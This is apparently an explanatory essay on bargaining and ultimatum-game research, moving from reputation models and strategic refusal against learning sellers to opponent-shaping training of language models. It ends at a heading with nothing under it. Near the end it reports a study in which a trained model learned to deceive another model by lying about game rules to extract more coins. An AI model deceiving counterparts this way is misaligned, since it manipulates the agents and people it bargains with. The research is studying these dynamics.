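People also seem to respond to a visible record. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that responders held out for larger offers when their past decisions were visible to proposers. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people played the ultimatum game repeatedly with the same opponent. Some responders rejected even fair offers to build a tough reputation and get a larger share. But reputation can't explain all human refusals. Fehr and Henrich point to numerous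 experiments in which many people punish unfairness even in anonymous, one-off encounters.

### Repeated deals with the same partner

Mandal and colleagues study repeated bargaining between the same proposer and responder. In each round, the proposer offers either half the pot or a small share, and the responder simultaneously demands one or the other. They fail to agree only if the offer is low and the demand is high. After each round, they play another with fixed probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − δ).

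Each player reacts only to what the other did in the previous round. Playing high means offering or demanding half, and playing low means offering or demanding little. The four simplest strategies are to always play high, always play low, copy the other side's last move, or do the opposite of it. Copiers start by playing high.

Mandal and colleagues ask which fair pairs of strategies are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of unfair newcomers can't spread among them. A population in which both sides copy can resist newcomers that always play low only if δ is below

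(1 − h) / (1 − l)

where h is the high share and l the low one.

A responder that copies the proposer's last offer refuses a persistent lowballer only once. Suppose the pot is $10 and a low offer is 50 cents. A proposer that always offers 50 cents gets nothing in the first round, because the responder demands $5. The responder then copies the low offer, and the proposer keeps $9.50 in every later round. If δ is the probability of another round, the proposer earns an average of $9.50 × δ per round over the expected length of the game, while a fair proposer earns $5. Lowballing therefore earns less than fair offers only if δ is below about 0.53, which means the game lasts about two rounds on average. In longer games, the proposer can make up for what it lost in the first round.

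A responder that demands half in every round doesn't have this weakness. When paired with proposers that copy, it can resist newcomers that always play low, no matter how long the game is.

Other newcomers can still undermine fair play. If all proposers are fair, a responder that would give in after one refusal earns as much as one that never gives in. Proposers that always make low offers can then profit from the responders that give in. No fair pair was stable against newcomers whose proposers copy and whose responders always demand little.

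Mandal and colleagues also simulated populations of up to 100 proposers and 100 responders, in which everyone began by playing low and strategies occasionally changed at random. When earnings strongly influenced which strategies spread, fairness was more common in short games than in long ones. In large populations, fairness dropped suddenly near the same critical value of δ. With 50 proposers, 50 responders and δ at 0.3, the most common populations had proposers that copied and responders that either copied or always demanded half. With δ at 0.9, populations in which both sides copied were almost absent.

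This is consistent with the earlier result that a longer series of deals protects responders. The ordinary responder in that example can go on refusing for as long as it is profitable, so a longer series gives it more time to benefit from its reputation. A responder that copies gives in after one round, which leaves the proposer more time to exploit it.

Mandal and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Their responder decides without seeing the offer, unlike in a normal ultimatum game, and their players remember only one round, while real players can remember more. Their players also never make mistakes, and mistakes matter for strategies that react to a single move.

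### When both sides may be stubborn

Proposers can have reputations too. In Abreu and Gul's model, two agents bargain over a sum of money, and each may be a stubborn type that demands a fixed share and rejects anything less. Either side can give in at any time, unlike in a game with a single final offer, and delay makes a deal worth less to both.

Once the two agents have made incompatible demands, one that shows any flexibility reveals that it is ordinary. Abreu and Gul prove that if offers can follow each other quickly, this agent concedes almost at once to a counterpart that may still be stubborn. Each side therefore either keeps to its demand or gives in completely, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede. Apart from who makes the first demand, the order in which the two can make offers does not affect the result.

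Write a₁ and a₂ for the shares the agents demand and r₂ for the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to agent 2. After the start, agent 1 concedes at the rate

r₂ × (1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1)

When agent 1 concedes at this rate, agent 2 does equally well by waiting or conceding. Agent 2 would always wait if agent 1 conceded faster, and would concede at once if agent 1 conceded more slowly.

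Suppose agents A and B are dividing $10, each demands $6, and each loses 10 percent of the deal's value per day. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.10 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 20 percent per day. An agent that concedes gets $4, so waiting costs it about 40 cents a day. Each day it waits, there is a roughly 20 percent chance that the other agent concedes, which would give it an extra $2, so its expected gain from waiting is also about 40 cents a day.

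The initial reputations determine who has to give in first. Say there is a 10 percent chance that A is stubborn and a 5 percent chance that B is. As the days pass without a concession, each looks more likely to be stubborn. At these rates A would appear certain to be stubborn after 11.5 days and B only after 15. But an ordinary B would have no reason to hold out once it was sure that A would never yield, so the two reputations must reach certainty together. B makes up the difference at the start by conceding immediately with probability

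1 − 0.05 / 0.10 = 50 percent

If B doesn't concede, A's estimate of the probability that B is stubborn jumps to 10 percent, equal to B's estimate for A. Both estimates then rise to 20 percent after 3.5 days and 40 percent after 7. If neither has conceded after 11.5 days, both are stubborn, and they never reach a deal.

An ordinary A expects $5 from this, because half the time it gets $6 at once and the other half of the time its position is worth $4. An ordinary B expects $4, and the remaining dollar is lost, almost all of it to delay.

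A smaller demand makes an agent stronger. If B demanded $5, and proposers thought a stubborn type with that demand was just as likely, B would concede faster and its reputation would grow faster. B's chance of having to give in at the start would fall from 50 to 11 percent. B would still expect only $4 as long as A demanded $6, but less of the money would be lost.

Abreu and Gul also consider agents that can imitate many different stubborn types. As the chance that either side really is stubborn approaches zero, delay disappears and patience determines the split, whatever either agent considers fair. Each agent's share becomes inversely proportional to the rate at which delay costs it money, so two equally patient agents split the money equally. If waiting costs B twice as much as it costs A, A gets $6.67 of $10.

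Hidden values can bring the delay back. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) studies a buyer who doesn't know whether the seller's costs are high or low. If the two possible costs are far enough apart and the low one is likely enough, the buyer makes an offer that only a low-cost seller would accept. A high-cost seller would lose money by agreeing, so its refusal is credible, and a low-cost seller is tempted to imitate it. Long delays then remain even when stubborn types are extremely rare.

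Access to an outside judge can help or hurt an agent that is trying to build a reputation. In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021), an agent can threaten to take the dispute to a court or arbitrator that can recognize a justified demand. An agent that could have made this threat and hasn't may seem to have a weak claim, so its reputation grows more slowly. If both sides can get a ruling very easily, in some equilibria neither builds a reputation and the bargaining never ends. A platform that offers quick arbitration to bargaining agents could therefore prolong some of their disputes.

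Some evidence suggests that people bargain this way. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory experiment and found that participants imitated the stubborn types. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) reports that these participants also made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts than the theory predicts. It adds that only about a third of negotiations on eBay's Best Offer system end in immediate agreement, though hidden values could also explain much of that.

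### One reputation in several negotiations

A company may use the same bargaining agent with many counterparts at once. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser extend Abreu and Gul's model to an agent that negotiates with two others, each of which can see whether the agent concedes to the other. The agent is either stubborn in both negotiations or ordinary in both.

Suppose the agent is bargaining with a large supplier and a small one. If it gives in to the large supplier, it proves that it is ordinary, while the small supplier might still be stubborn. An agent known to be ordinary must immediately concede to one that may be stubborn, so it gives in to the small supplier as well.

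The effect on earnings depends on who has the strongest reputation. In the following example, each negotiation is over $10, and all three parties demand $6.

| | Chance of being stubborn | Expects if the negotiations are private | Expects if concessions are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large supplier | 40% | $5.50 | $5.00 |
| Agent (both deals) | 10% | $9.00 | $8.00 |
| Small supplier | 5% | $4.00 | $4.59 |

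When negotiations are private, the small supplier has a weaker reputation than the agent and gives in at the start half the time. When concessions are public, the large supplier waits at first while the other two bargain, and the agent now gives in to both suppliers at the start 29 percent of the time. The small supplier gains because the agent faces a stronger opponent elsewhere, but the large supplier does worse than in a private negotiation.

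The agent still loses $1 even when stubborn types are very rare, as long as all three parties' chances of being stubborn shrink toward zero in the same proportions. But spillovers make no difference unless one supplier has a stronger reputation than everyone else. An agent whose reputation is at least as strong as each supplier's gets the same results as it would in two private negotiations.

Partial secrecy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each supplier sees when the other negotiation ends but not who conceded. Any agreement then makes the agent look less likely to be stubborn, because the agent may have conceded, which a stubborn agent never does. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser show that the agent can then be worse off than in private negotiations, even if it and both suppliers start with equal reputations. The same can happen when the agent bargains with the suppliers one after the other.

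### When reputation fails to protect the responder

The value of a reputation depends on how many future proposers will know about it. By the earlier calculation, a responder that refuses every offer of q dollars out of $10 comes out ahead only if proposers know its policy in more than a fraction q / 5 of its deals. In the first deal it has no record to show. If there is another deal after each one with probability δ, and each later proposer knows the record with probability w, the condition becomes

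δ × w > q / 5

For $2 offers, the product of δ and the share of proposers who see the record has to exceed 0.4. This means δ must be above 0.4 if every proposer sees the record, and above 0.8 if only half do. For $4 offers, the product has to exceed 0.8, which requires an average of more than five deals even if every proposer sees the record.

A responder that refuses a low offer loses the deal, and it gains nothing later if nobody records the refusal. This can happen when two agents negotiate privately, or when a log shows that a negotiation ended but not what the proposer offered. If a record covers only completed sales, other agents can use it to identify a responder that accepts low offers, but they can't tell one that refuses them from a newcomer. They can't identify the responder that accepts low offers either if it can easily start again under a new name.

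When both sides have equally strong reputations, those reputations can fail to protect either one. If A and B each have a 10 percent chance of being stubborn and both demand $6, neither has to give in at the start. Each expects $4, so $2 of the $10 is lost. If both demand $9, each expects only $1, and the standoff can last 184 days at the same 10 percent daily cost of delay. Lowering that daily cost doesn't reduce these losses, because both sides then take longer to concede.

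## What a learning proposer infers from refusals

A responder's record can protect it only if proposers draw the right conclusion from it. Suppose a proposer starts with no information about the responder. After each answer, it updates its estimate of how often the responder accepts offers of that size, then uses its estimates to choose the next offer. If the responder refuses lowball offers often enough to make them unprofitable, the proposer should eventually learn this and switch to fair ones. How soon it does so depends on how often the responder refuses.

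### How many offers it takes

Suppose the proposer knows that the responder always accepts $5 and wants to find out whether offering $4 would earn more. Each $4 offer earns it either $6 or nothing. If the responder accepts 83 percent of the time, the proposer averages $4.98, which is 2 cents less than it gets from a fair offer. But the results of single offers vary so much that 2 cents is very hard to detect. After n offers, the standard error of the proposer's average is

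6 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the acceptance rate. The 2-cent gap equals two standard errors only after about 50,000 offers. At that point there is still a 2 percent chance that the proposer's average points the wrong way.

If the responder accepts $4 only 60 percent of the time, the proposer averages $3.60. The gap is now $1.40, and about 18 offers are enough to detect it.

| Responder accepts $4 | Proposer expects | Offers needed | Responder loses per offer | Responder loses in total |
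|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | $4.98 | 50,800 | $1.68 | $85,000 |
| 80% | $4.80 | 576 | $1.80 | $1,040 |
| 75% | $4.50 | 108 | $2.00 | $216 |
| 60% | $3.60 | 18 | $2.60 | $47 |
| 50% | $3.00 | 9 | $3.00 | $27 |

(The losses are relative to an equal split. The table is only an illustration, since it assumes that the acceptance rate never changes and that the proposer tests a single offer.)

Mild retaliation wastes less on each offer, but a proposer learns from it slowly, so the total loss can be far larger. Yudkowsky's formula with an exponent of 1.01 leaves a gap of less than a cent, which would take about 240,000 offers to detect. With an exponent of 1.5, it would take about 140. A responder that expects to face a learner should therefore refuse more often than one whose policy is visible, especially if it will meet each proposer only a few times, as agents in a live competition may.

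Few proposers would run a test of 50,000 offers. A simpler learner might offer $4 until its average payoff falls below $5, then offer $5 from then on. A single refusal among its first five offers is enough to make it switch. The chance of at least one such refusal is 61 percent if the responder accepts 83 percent of $4 offers, and 92 percent if it accepts 60 percent. The same learner can also switch too soon. If a responder accepts 90 percent of $4 offers, the proposer could average $5.40 by continuing to make them, but it has a 41 percent chance of switching to $5 because of a refusal in the first five offers.

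The proposer also learns only about the offers it makes. If a responder refuses $2, the proposer doesn't find out whether it would have accepted $3. This is what computer scientists call a bandit problem, where the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," slang for a slot machine.

### Refusing in order to mislead the learner

A responder that knows the proposer is learning can refuse offers it would otherwise accept, so that the proposer learns to offer more.

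Most of the theory about this concerns repeated posted-price selling, in which a seller (the proposer) repeatedly names a price and the same buyer (the responder) accepts or refuses it. If an item costs the seller nothing and is worth $10 to the buyer, a price of $7 amounts to offering the buyer $3 out of $10. One difference is that the seller doesn't know the item is worth $10 to the buyer.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analyses this problem for online advertising. Websites sell advertising space through automated auctions, many of which have only one bidder. The website's minimum price is then a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the website may make thousands of these offers to the same advertiser in a day.

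Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) defines regret as what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned minus what the algorithm earned. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

Against a buyer that accepts every price below $10, a no-regret seller eventually learns to charge almost $10. If the buyer instead refuses everything above $1, higher prices earn nothing, and the seller soon charges $1 or less in nearly every round. The seller's regret is low because $1 was the best fixed price against this buyer, even though the item is worth $10 to the buyer. Amin and colleagues point out that the lower an algorithm's regret, the faster the buyer can mislead it. Against such a learner, a responder can keep $9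 of the $10 without revealing its policy, though it has to give up some deals first.

They therefore propose a different measure, strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the seller would have earned by charging the best fixed price to a truthful buyer, one that accepts whenever the price is below its value. When the item is always worth $10 to the buyer, that price is essentially $10. A seller with no strategic regret therefore gets nearly the whole gain, so success as defined in this literature is very bad for the responder.

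### Why the buyer's patience matters

Strategic refusal costs money now and pays off later, so it suits patient buyers. A discount factor γ measures patience. A gain one round from now is worth γ times as much to the buyer as the same gain now. An advertiser may discount steeply because an ad is worth much less if it doesn't reach people soon after they look at a product.

The simplest algorithm that Amin and colleagues propose, called Monotone, starts at the highest possible price and lowers it by a small fraction after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price never changes again. For 10,000 rounds, they recommend cutting the price by about 1 percent each time. If the price starts at $10 and the item is worth exactly $10, a buyer that knows the algorithm does best by acting as follows:

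| Discount factor | Refusals before accepting | Price it then pays | Gain per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | $9.14 | $0.86 |
| 0.99 | 69 | $5.03 | $4.97 |
| 0.999 | 240 | $0.92 | $9.08 |
| 1 (no discounting) | about 460 | $0.10 | $9.90 |

The buyer's share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything, and a discount factor of 0.99 happens to produce a nearly equal split without any notion of fairness.

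Amin and colleagues prove that Monotone has no strategic regret in the long run if the buyer is impatient enough. Their second algorithm, Phased, handles buyers whose value changes from round toround. It alternates between trying every price and charging the one that earned most. While the seller charges the chosen price, the buyer has no reason to lie, because its answers don't affect later prices. During the trial rounds, the seller tries each price so many times that lying costs an impatient buyer more than it gains.

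The assumption of impatience is necessary. If a buyer doesn't discount the future, for any algorithm there is some buyer value at which the seller's strategic regret is at least a twelfth of the highest possible value per round. With values of up to $10, that is at least 83 cents per round, however long the two keep trading. The proof relies on the buyer's ability to act as if the item were worth less to it. Each value it might imitate leads to a particular sequence of prices and purchases, so the buyer can choose the sequence it prefers. The seller could learn the buyer's true values by charging random prices, since the buyer would gain nothing by lying. But once the seller uses what it has learned to set prices, lying becomes profitable again.

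For bargaining agents, the time between deals probably matters more than anything in their code. A company that renews a contract once a year may noticeably discount the next deal. An agent that makes hundreds of small deals a day has almost no reason to discount the next one, so it can sustain many strategic refusals.

### How sellers discourage strategic refusals

If a buyer is truthful, a seller can quickly find the buyer's value by binary search, starting at $5 and then trying $7.50 after an acceptance or $2.50 after a refusal. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, call this "too aggressive", because a buyer that values the item at $10 can keep every later price below $5 by falsely refusing the first one. They also show that Monotone and similar algorithms are too cautious, because they lose a lot of revenue while lowering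 the price, even when the buyer is truthful.

Their solution is to repeat a refused price for r rounds before lowering it. The buyer then has to give up r deals to get one price cut. They prove that a buyer with value v will refuse a price p only if

v − p < γʳ × (D + γ × U) / ((1 − γ) × (1 − γʳ))

where D is the furthest the price could ever fall after the refusal and U is how much it would rise after an acceptance. Suppose D and U are both $1. If the discount factor is 0.9, then with 40 repetitions the buyer will refuse only prices that leave it less than about 29 cents. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller needs about 650 repetitions for the same effect.

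Later algorithms lose less than Monotone. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) compares how fast the algorithms' strategic regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Monotone's regret grows in proportion to √T, and the regret of Mohri and Muñoz Medina's algorithm grows no faster than log T × log log T. Drutsa presents an algorithm whose regret grows only as log log T, the slowest rate possible even against a truthful buyer. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log log T is about 2.2, although the constants that multiply them also matter.

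Drutsa's algorithm starts with prices that are good for the buyer, raises them as the buyer accepts, and never lowers them, so a refusal can at best delay an increase. He designed it this way after finding that, within a broad class of algorithms that aren't given the number of rounds in advance, even two successive price cuts can ruin the seller's results. A proposer built on this principle would start with a generous offer and never improve it in response to a refusal.

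*Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) describes another approach, in which a seller with many buyers privately chooses which bids to learn from, so that no single bid has much influence on later prices. More than a decade after Amin and colleagues' proof, this method still depends on impatient buyers, since it requires every buyer's discount factor to stay below some limit less than 1.

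Buyers can mislead a learner by misreporting their characteristics as well as by refusing offers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sellers that base prices on the characteristics each buyer reports. Buyers then adjust their reports to look less willing to pay. In some rounds, the seller can instead set a price that doesn't depend on the report. Buyers then have no reason to distort their reports, so the seller can learn from those rounds.

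### When the seller can't commit to an algorithm

Most of these results assume that the seller announces its algorithm and sticks to it. A seller that isn't bound this way will use whatever it has learned, and buyers know this. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies such a seller when some buyers are sophisticated and plan ahead, while others are naive and accept any price below their value. The seller can't tell which kind it faces. The naive buyers correspond to responders that accept every profitable offer.

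With only two deals and values spread evenly over a range, the seller's best approach depends on how many buyers are sophisticated. If fewer than about 63 percent are, the seller targets the naive buyers by starting with a high price and then lowering it. Above that level, it starts with a low price and then raises it, and it earns less.

When almost all buyers are sophisticated, adding some naive ones reduces the seller's revenue further. A refusal might now come from a naive buyer who really does have a low value, so a sophisticated buyer can more convincingly pretend to have one, and more of them refuse.

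Over a long series of deals, the effect reverses. Earlier models with only sophisticated, patient buyers had an equilibrium in which the seller gives up on learning and, if the item might be worthless to the buyer, hands it over for free every time. Patel and colleagues show that this equilibrium disappears if there are any naive buyers. They find other equilibria in which the seller learns a lot and earns a substantial fraction of what it could get by committing to a price policy, even if naive buyers are extremely rare. These more profitable equilibria can also exist without naive buyers, so the theory doesn't settle how much a patient responder can gain by refusing.

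### When both sides are learning

In the posted-price models, the buyer already knows how to exploit the seller. Two newly trained agents may both start with no knowledge of how to bargain, and the responder then has to learn that refusing is worthwhile while the proposer is still learning whether the responder will refuse.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, simulate this with Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of how much each action will earn in each situation, including later rewards. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

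new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and γ is the discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but 1 percent of the time it explores by choosing at random.

In the main simulation, two agents take turns as proposer and responder. With a $10 pot, the proposer can offer $3, $5 or $8, and the responder sets its minimum at one of the same amounts without seeing the offer. The "situation" is what both did in the previous round. Fair offers and demands dominate when the agents learn slowly (small α) and give future payoffs a lot of weight (large γ). If γ is low, responders have no reason to give up money now for better offers later, so they settle for $3. If α is high, the agents overwrite their experience so quickly that their behaviour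 becomes erratic.

The size of the low offer also matters, and mildly unfair offers are again the hardest to eliminate. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, play is almost always fair when the low offer is $1, about 80 percent fair when it is $2.50, and about evenly split between fair and unfair when it is $4.50.

These percentages are averages over separate runs, most of which settle on one outcome. Zheng and colleagues trace how this happens. Combinations that lead to refusals die out first. In some of the remaining runs, the proposer offers $5 to a responder that would accept $3. The responder gets $5 whether its minimum is $3 or $5, so it doesn't learn to raise its minimum. Eventually the proposer tries $3, the responder accepts, and the proposer keeps offering it. The responder may then experiment with demanding $5. If the proposer gives in, both sides settle on the fair split. If not, the responder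 goes back to accepting $3, and after a while neither side changes.

The update rule shows why the unfair outcome is so stable. A proposer that always keeps $7 comes to value doing so at $70, counting future rounds with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and it values the fair split at $50. One refusal lowers the $70 estimate by only $2.50. If the proposer expects fair deals after each refusal, it would take 16 refusals in quick succession to bring the estimate below $50. But a settled responder refuses only when it explores, about once in 150 rounds, and the proposer's estimate recovers most of the loss before the next refusal. A responder can therefore teach the proposer to be fair only early on, while both are still undecided.

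Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agents' own pursuit of reward is enough to explain fairness. But the first stage of their simulation alone takes about 60,000 rounds, and they measure the results after 100 million. Two companies' agents are unlikely to bargain that many times while both are still learning. The simulated agents also have only three options.

More recent work supports the basic pattern but complicates it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that Q-learning agents on a grid were also fairer when they valued past experience and future rewards, and fairer than agents that imitated successful neighbours. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the 2024 study, adds a second goal by giving both sides a bonus whenever their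 payoffs are equal. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the bonus counts compared with money. With a weight of 0, about 85 percent of offers and demands are fair.

At a weight of one half and a bonus equivalent to $2, proposers almost always offer $5, but responders set their minimum at $3 more often than at $5. A refusal earns the responder the bonus because it leaves both sides with nothing, which counts as equal. But if a proposer offers $3 while exploring, accepting is worth half of $3 to the responder, or $1.50, while refusing is worth half of the $2 bonus, or $1. At a weight of 0.8, accepting $3 is worth 60 cents and refusing is worth $1.60, so responders go back to demanding $5.

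The responders in the middle case would accept low offers. They get fair offers only because the proposers they trained with have objectives that include fairness, and a proposer that maximized only its own money could offer them $3 and keep $7. An agent's record of getting fair offers in training is therefore poor evidence that it can deter lowball offers from proposers it hasn't trained with.

### Why the faster learner can lose

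A refused offer gives both sides a reason to concede, and the split can depend on who concedes faster. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008), an agent whose attempts to reach a deal all fail offers more as a proposer and demands less as a responder. Suppose a proposer first offers $2 and the responder demands $6. If the proposer adds 10 cents after each failure and the responder gives up 30 cents, they meet at $3 after ten failures. If the speeds are reversed, they meet at $5. Any split that enough of these agents adopt can become the norm, because an agent that deviates from it loses deals.

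The responder usually has the easier lesson to learn. Accepting $3 earns it $3 and refusing earns nothing, which it can discover by trying each once. The benefit of refusing appears only later, and only if the proposer changes its offers in response. Meanwhile, a proposer facing a 60 percent acceptance rate needs about 18 offers to see that $4 is a bad one. By that time the responder may have stopped refusing. (Opponent shaping, which trains an agent to consider how its actions affect what others learn, is an attempt to solve this problem.)

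An experiment at the AI company DeepMind shows the same thing in a more complicated setting. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world where some agents specialize in growing apples and others in growing bananas, and they trade fruit. In the standard version, two nearby agents trade when their offers are compatible. Both kinds of farmer learned to make offers and traded one apple for one banana, and each kind earned a reward of about 1,000 per episode.

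The researchers then added actions that let an agent accept the best offer nearby. The apple farmers soon stopped making offers and only accepted them. The banana farmers adjusted their offers to take advantage of this, and the price of an apple fell to 0.83 bananas. Johanson and colleagues suggest that accepting was easier to learn because there were only two ways to accept, compared with 18 possible offers.

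They repeated the experiment with different numbers of apple and banana trees. In all 14 runs, one group made all the offers and the other only accepted, and the group that made the offers got a better price than it did under the standard rules with the same trees. The growers of the scarcer fruit usually made the offers, but scarcity alone can't explain the change in price, because the trees were the same under both sets of rules. They ran each setting only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

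The agents that accepted weren't worse off in absolute terms, at least when both fruits were equally common. There were more trades, and the apple farmers still earned slightly over 1,000. But the banana farmers' reward rose to almost 1,500, so they took nearly all of the extra gain. They might have taken more without competition from each other for customers, which a lone proposer doesn't face.

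Johanson and colleagues cite two earlier negotiation studies with similar results. In one, from 2021, an agent that could accept offers tended to end up accepting everything. Requiring both sides to make offers removed the advantage there, as it did in the fruit market. That remedy changes the rules of the negotiation, so it can't help a responder that receives a final offer.

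## Training agents that cooperate without being exploited

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Ordinarily, each update treats the counterpart's policy as fixed, so a responder gets no credit for making the proposer fairer.

### Why ordinary learners come to accept

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) demonstrates the problem in an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, $5 or $2 out of $10. The responder learns how often to accept $2. If the proposer makes the fair offer with probability f and the responder accepts $2 with probability a, the responder earns an average of

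5 × f + 2 × a × (1 − f)

The responder's expected payoff rises with a, its probability of accepting a $2 offer, as long as the proposer sometimes makes that offer. Every ordinary update therefore makes the responder more willing to accept. Once a passes 5/8, low offers earn the proposer more than fair ones, so the proposer's updates push it toward making low offers.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced opponent shaping. Its method, LOLA, predicts how one ordinary update will change the counterpart's policy, then maximizes the agent's own payoff after that change.

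Suppose the proposer makes a fair offer half the time and the responder accepts $2 offers 60 percent of the time. If the responder accepts these low offers one percentage point more often, it gains 1 cent on average. But a low offer now earns the proposer an average of $4.88 instead of $4.80, so the proposer has less reason to move toward fairness. Suppose it shifts its policy by five percentage points for each dollar of difference between the two offers' average earnings. Its chance of making a fair offer then rises by 0.6 points instead of 1, which costs the responder about 1.5 cents. An ordinary learner counts only the 1-cent gain and accepts low offers more often, while a LOLA learner also counts the loss and accepts them less often.

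The result depends on how fast the proposer learns. If it shifted by only one percentage point per dollar, the responder would lose 0.3 cents from the change in offers and still do better by accepting. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* likewise finds that LOLA moves the responder toward refusing only at a high enough learning rate, and only for some combinations of policies. Stable Opponent Shaping, a later method with better guarantees that learning will converge, never does so in this game.

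LOLA also assumes that the counterpart is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) instead looks for updates in which each agent correctly predicts what the other does. Of the algorithms the paper compares, only COLA consistently reaches the fair solution in the ultimatum game. But unlike LOLA, it doesn't learn tit-for-tat (copying the other side's last move) in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

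These are small mathematical games in which a learner can calculate how the other side's policy will change. Language models have billions of parameters, and the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the parameter count.

### Two bargaining games for language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, each lasting ten rounds.

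In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to an agent. Both can see all the values, and they disagree about at least one kind of item. Each agent names the number of each item it wants to keep, without seeing the other's request. For each kind of item, an agent then receives

10 × own request / (the larger of 10 and the two requests combined)

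If the requests total ten items or fewer, both agents get what they asked for. If both ask for all ten, each gets five. If one asks for ten and the other for five, they get 6.7 and 3.3.

Trust-and-Split uses the same rule to divide ten coins, but the values are private. Each agent draws rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, which may be a lie, before making its request. Afterwards, both agents see both hands and both requests.

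The agents earn the most together if the one with the winning hand takes all the coins. Since each wins about half the time, each then averages 50 points per round. But an agent with the losing hand can always get something by asking for coins. If it asks for all ten, it gains 5 points and the other agent loses 50. When both agents do this in every round, their average falls to 27.5.

Piche and colleagues used ordinary self-play training, in which a model trains against copies of itself, and rewarded each agent only for its own points. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games, though some of the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before becoming greedy too. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to ask for everything, including items they valued less than the other agent did. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands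 but still asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues next trained a small Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose policy stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which would make its losing hand the winning one, and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one example the researchers examined, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't consider whether the other agent might be lying.

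GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort, so it might have noticed the trick with more time to think. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had a similar result. That run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in model access fees. If a company builds its bargaining agent on a publicly available model, a counterpart may be able to practise against that model privately and learn much of the agent's policy before the two negotiate.

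### The Advantage Alignment update

Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for language models. An action's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the average reward in comparable games. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

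A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × [sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k)]

Here A₂(t) is the counterpart's advantage from the same action, γ is a discount factor that gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has been doing lately. If the agent has been doing well, the extra term encourages actions that help the counterpart, and if the agent has been doing badly, it encourages actions that hurt the counterpart.

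Split No-Comm uses β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantages in the first two rounds were −2 and −1, their weighted sum is 0.81 × (−2) + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.52, which becomes −2.27 when multiplied by β × γ. Suppose that in the third round a generous request loses the agent 1 point and gains the counterpart 2, while a greedy one does the opposite.

| First two rounds | Request now | Own advantage | Counterpart's advantage | Ordinary update | Advantage Alignment |
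|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went badly (−2, −1) | Generous | −1 | +2 | −1 | −5.5 |
| Went badly (−2, −1) | Greedy | +1 | −2 | +1 | +5.5 |
| Went well (+2, +1) | Generous | −1 | +2 | −1 | +3.5 |
| Went well (+2, +1) | Greedy | +1 | −2 | +1 | −3.5 |

The ordinary update favours the greedy request whatever happened before. With the extra term, the agent learns to be generous after good rounds and greedy after bad ones, which is close to tit-for-tat.

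If β is too small, training drifts back to greedy play. If it is too large, an agent can increase the extra term by making its own results worse, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. For each game, Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably kept training away from greedy play.

The update uses A₂, so the trainer has to know the other agent's rewards. This is easy in self-play, where the same developer runs both sides, and would be much harder with another company's agent. Once deployed, the agent doesn't need to know those rewards. It is an ordinary language model that takes as input its own hand, the messages and the record of past rounds, and its response to greed is already part of its policy.

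### How the trained agents performed

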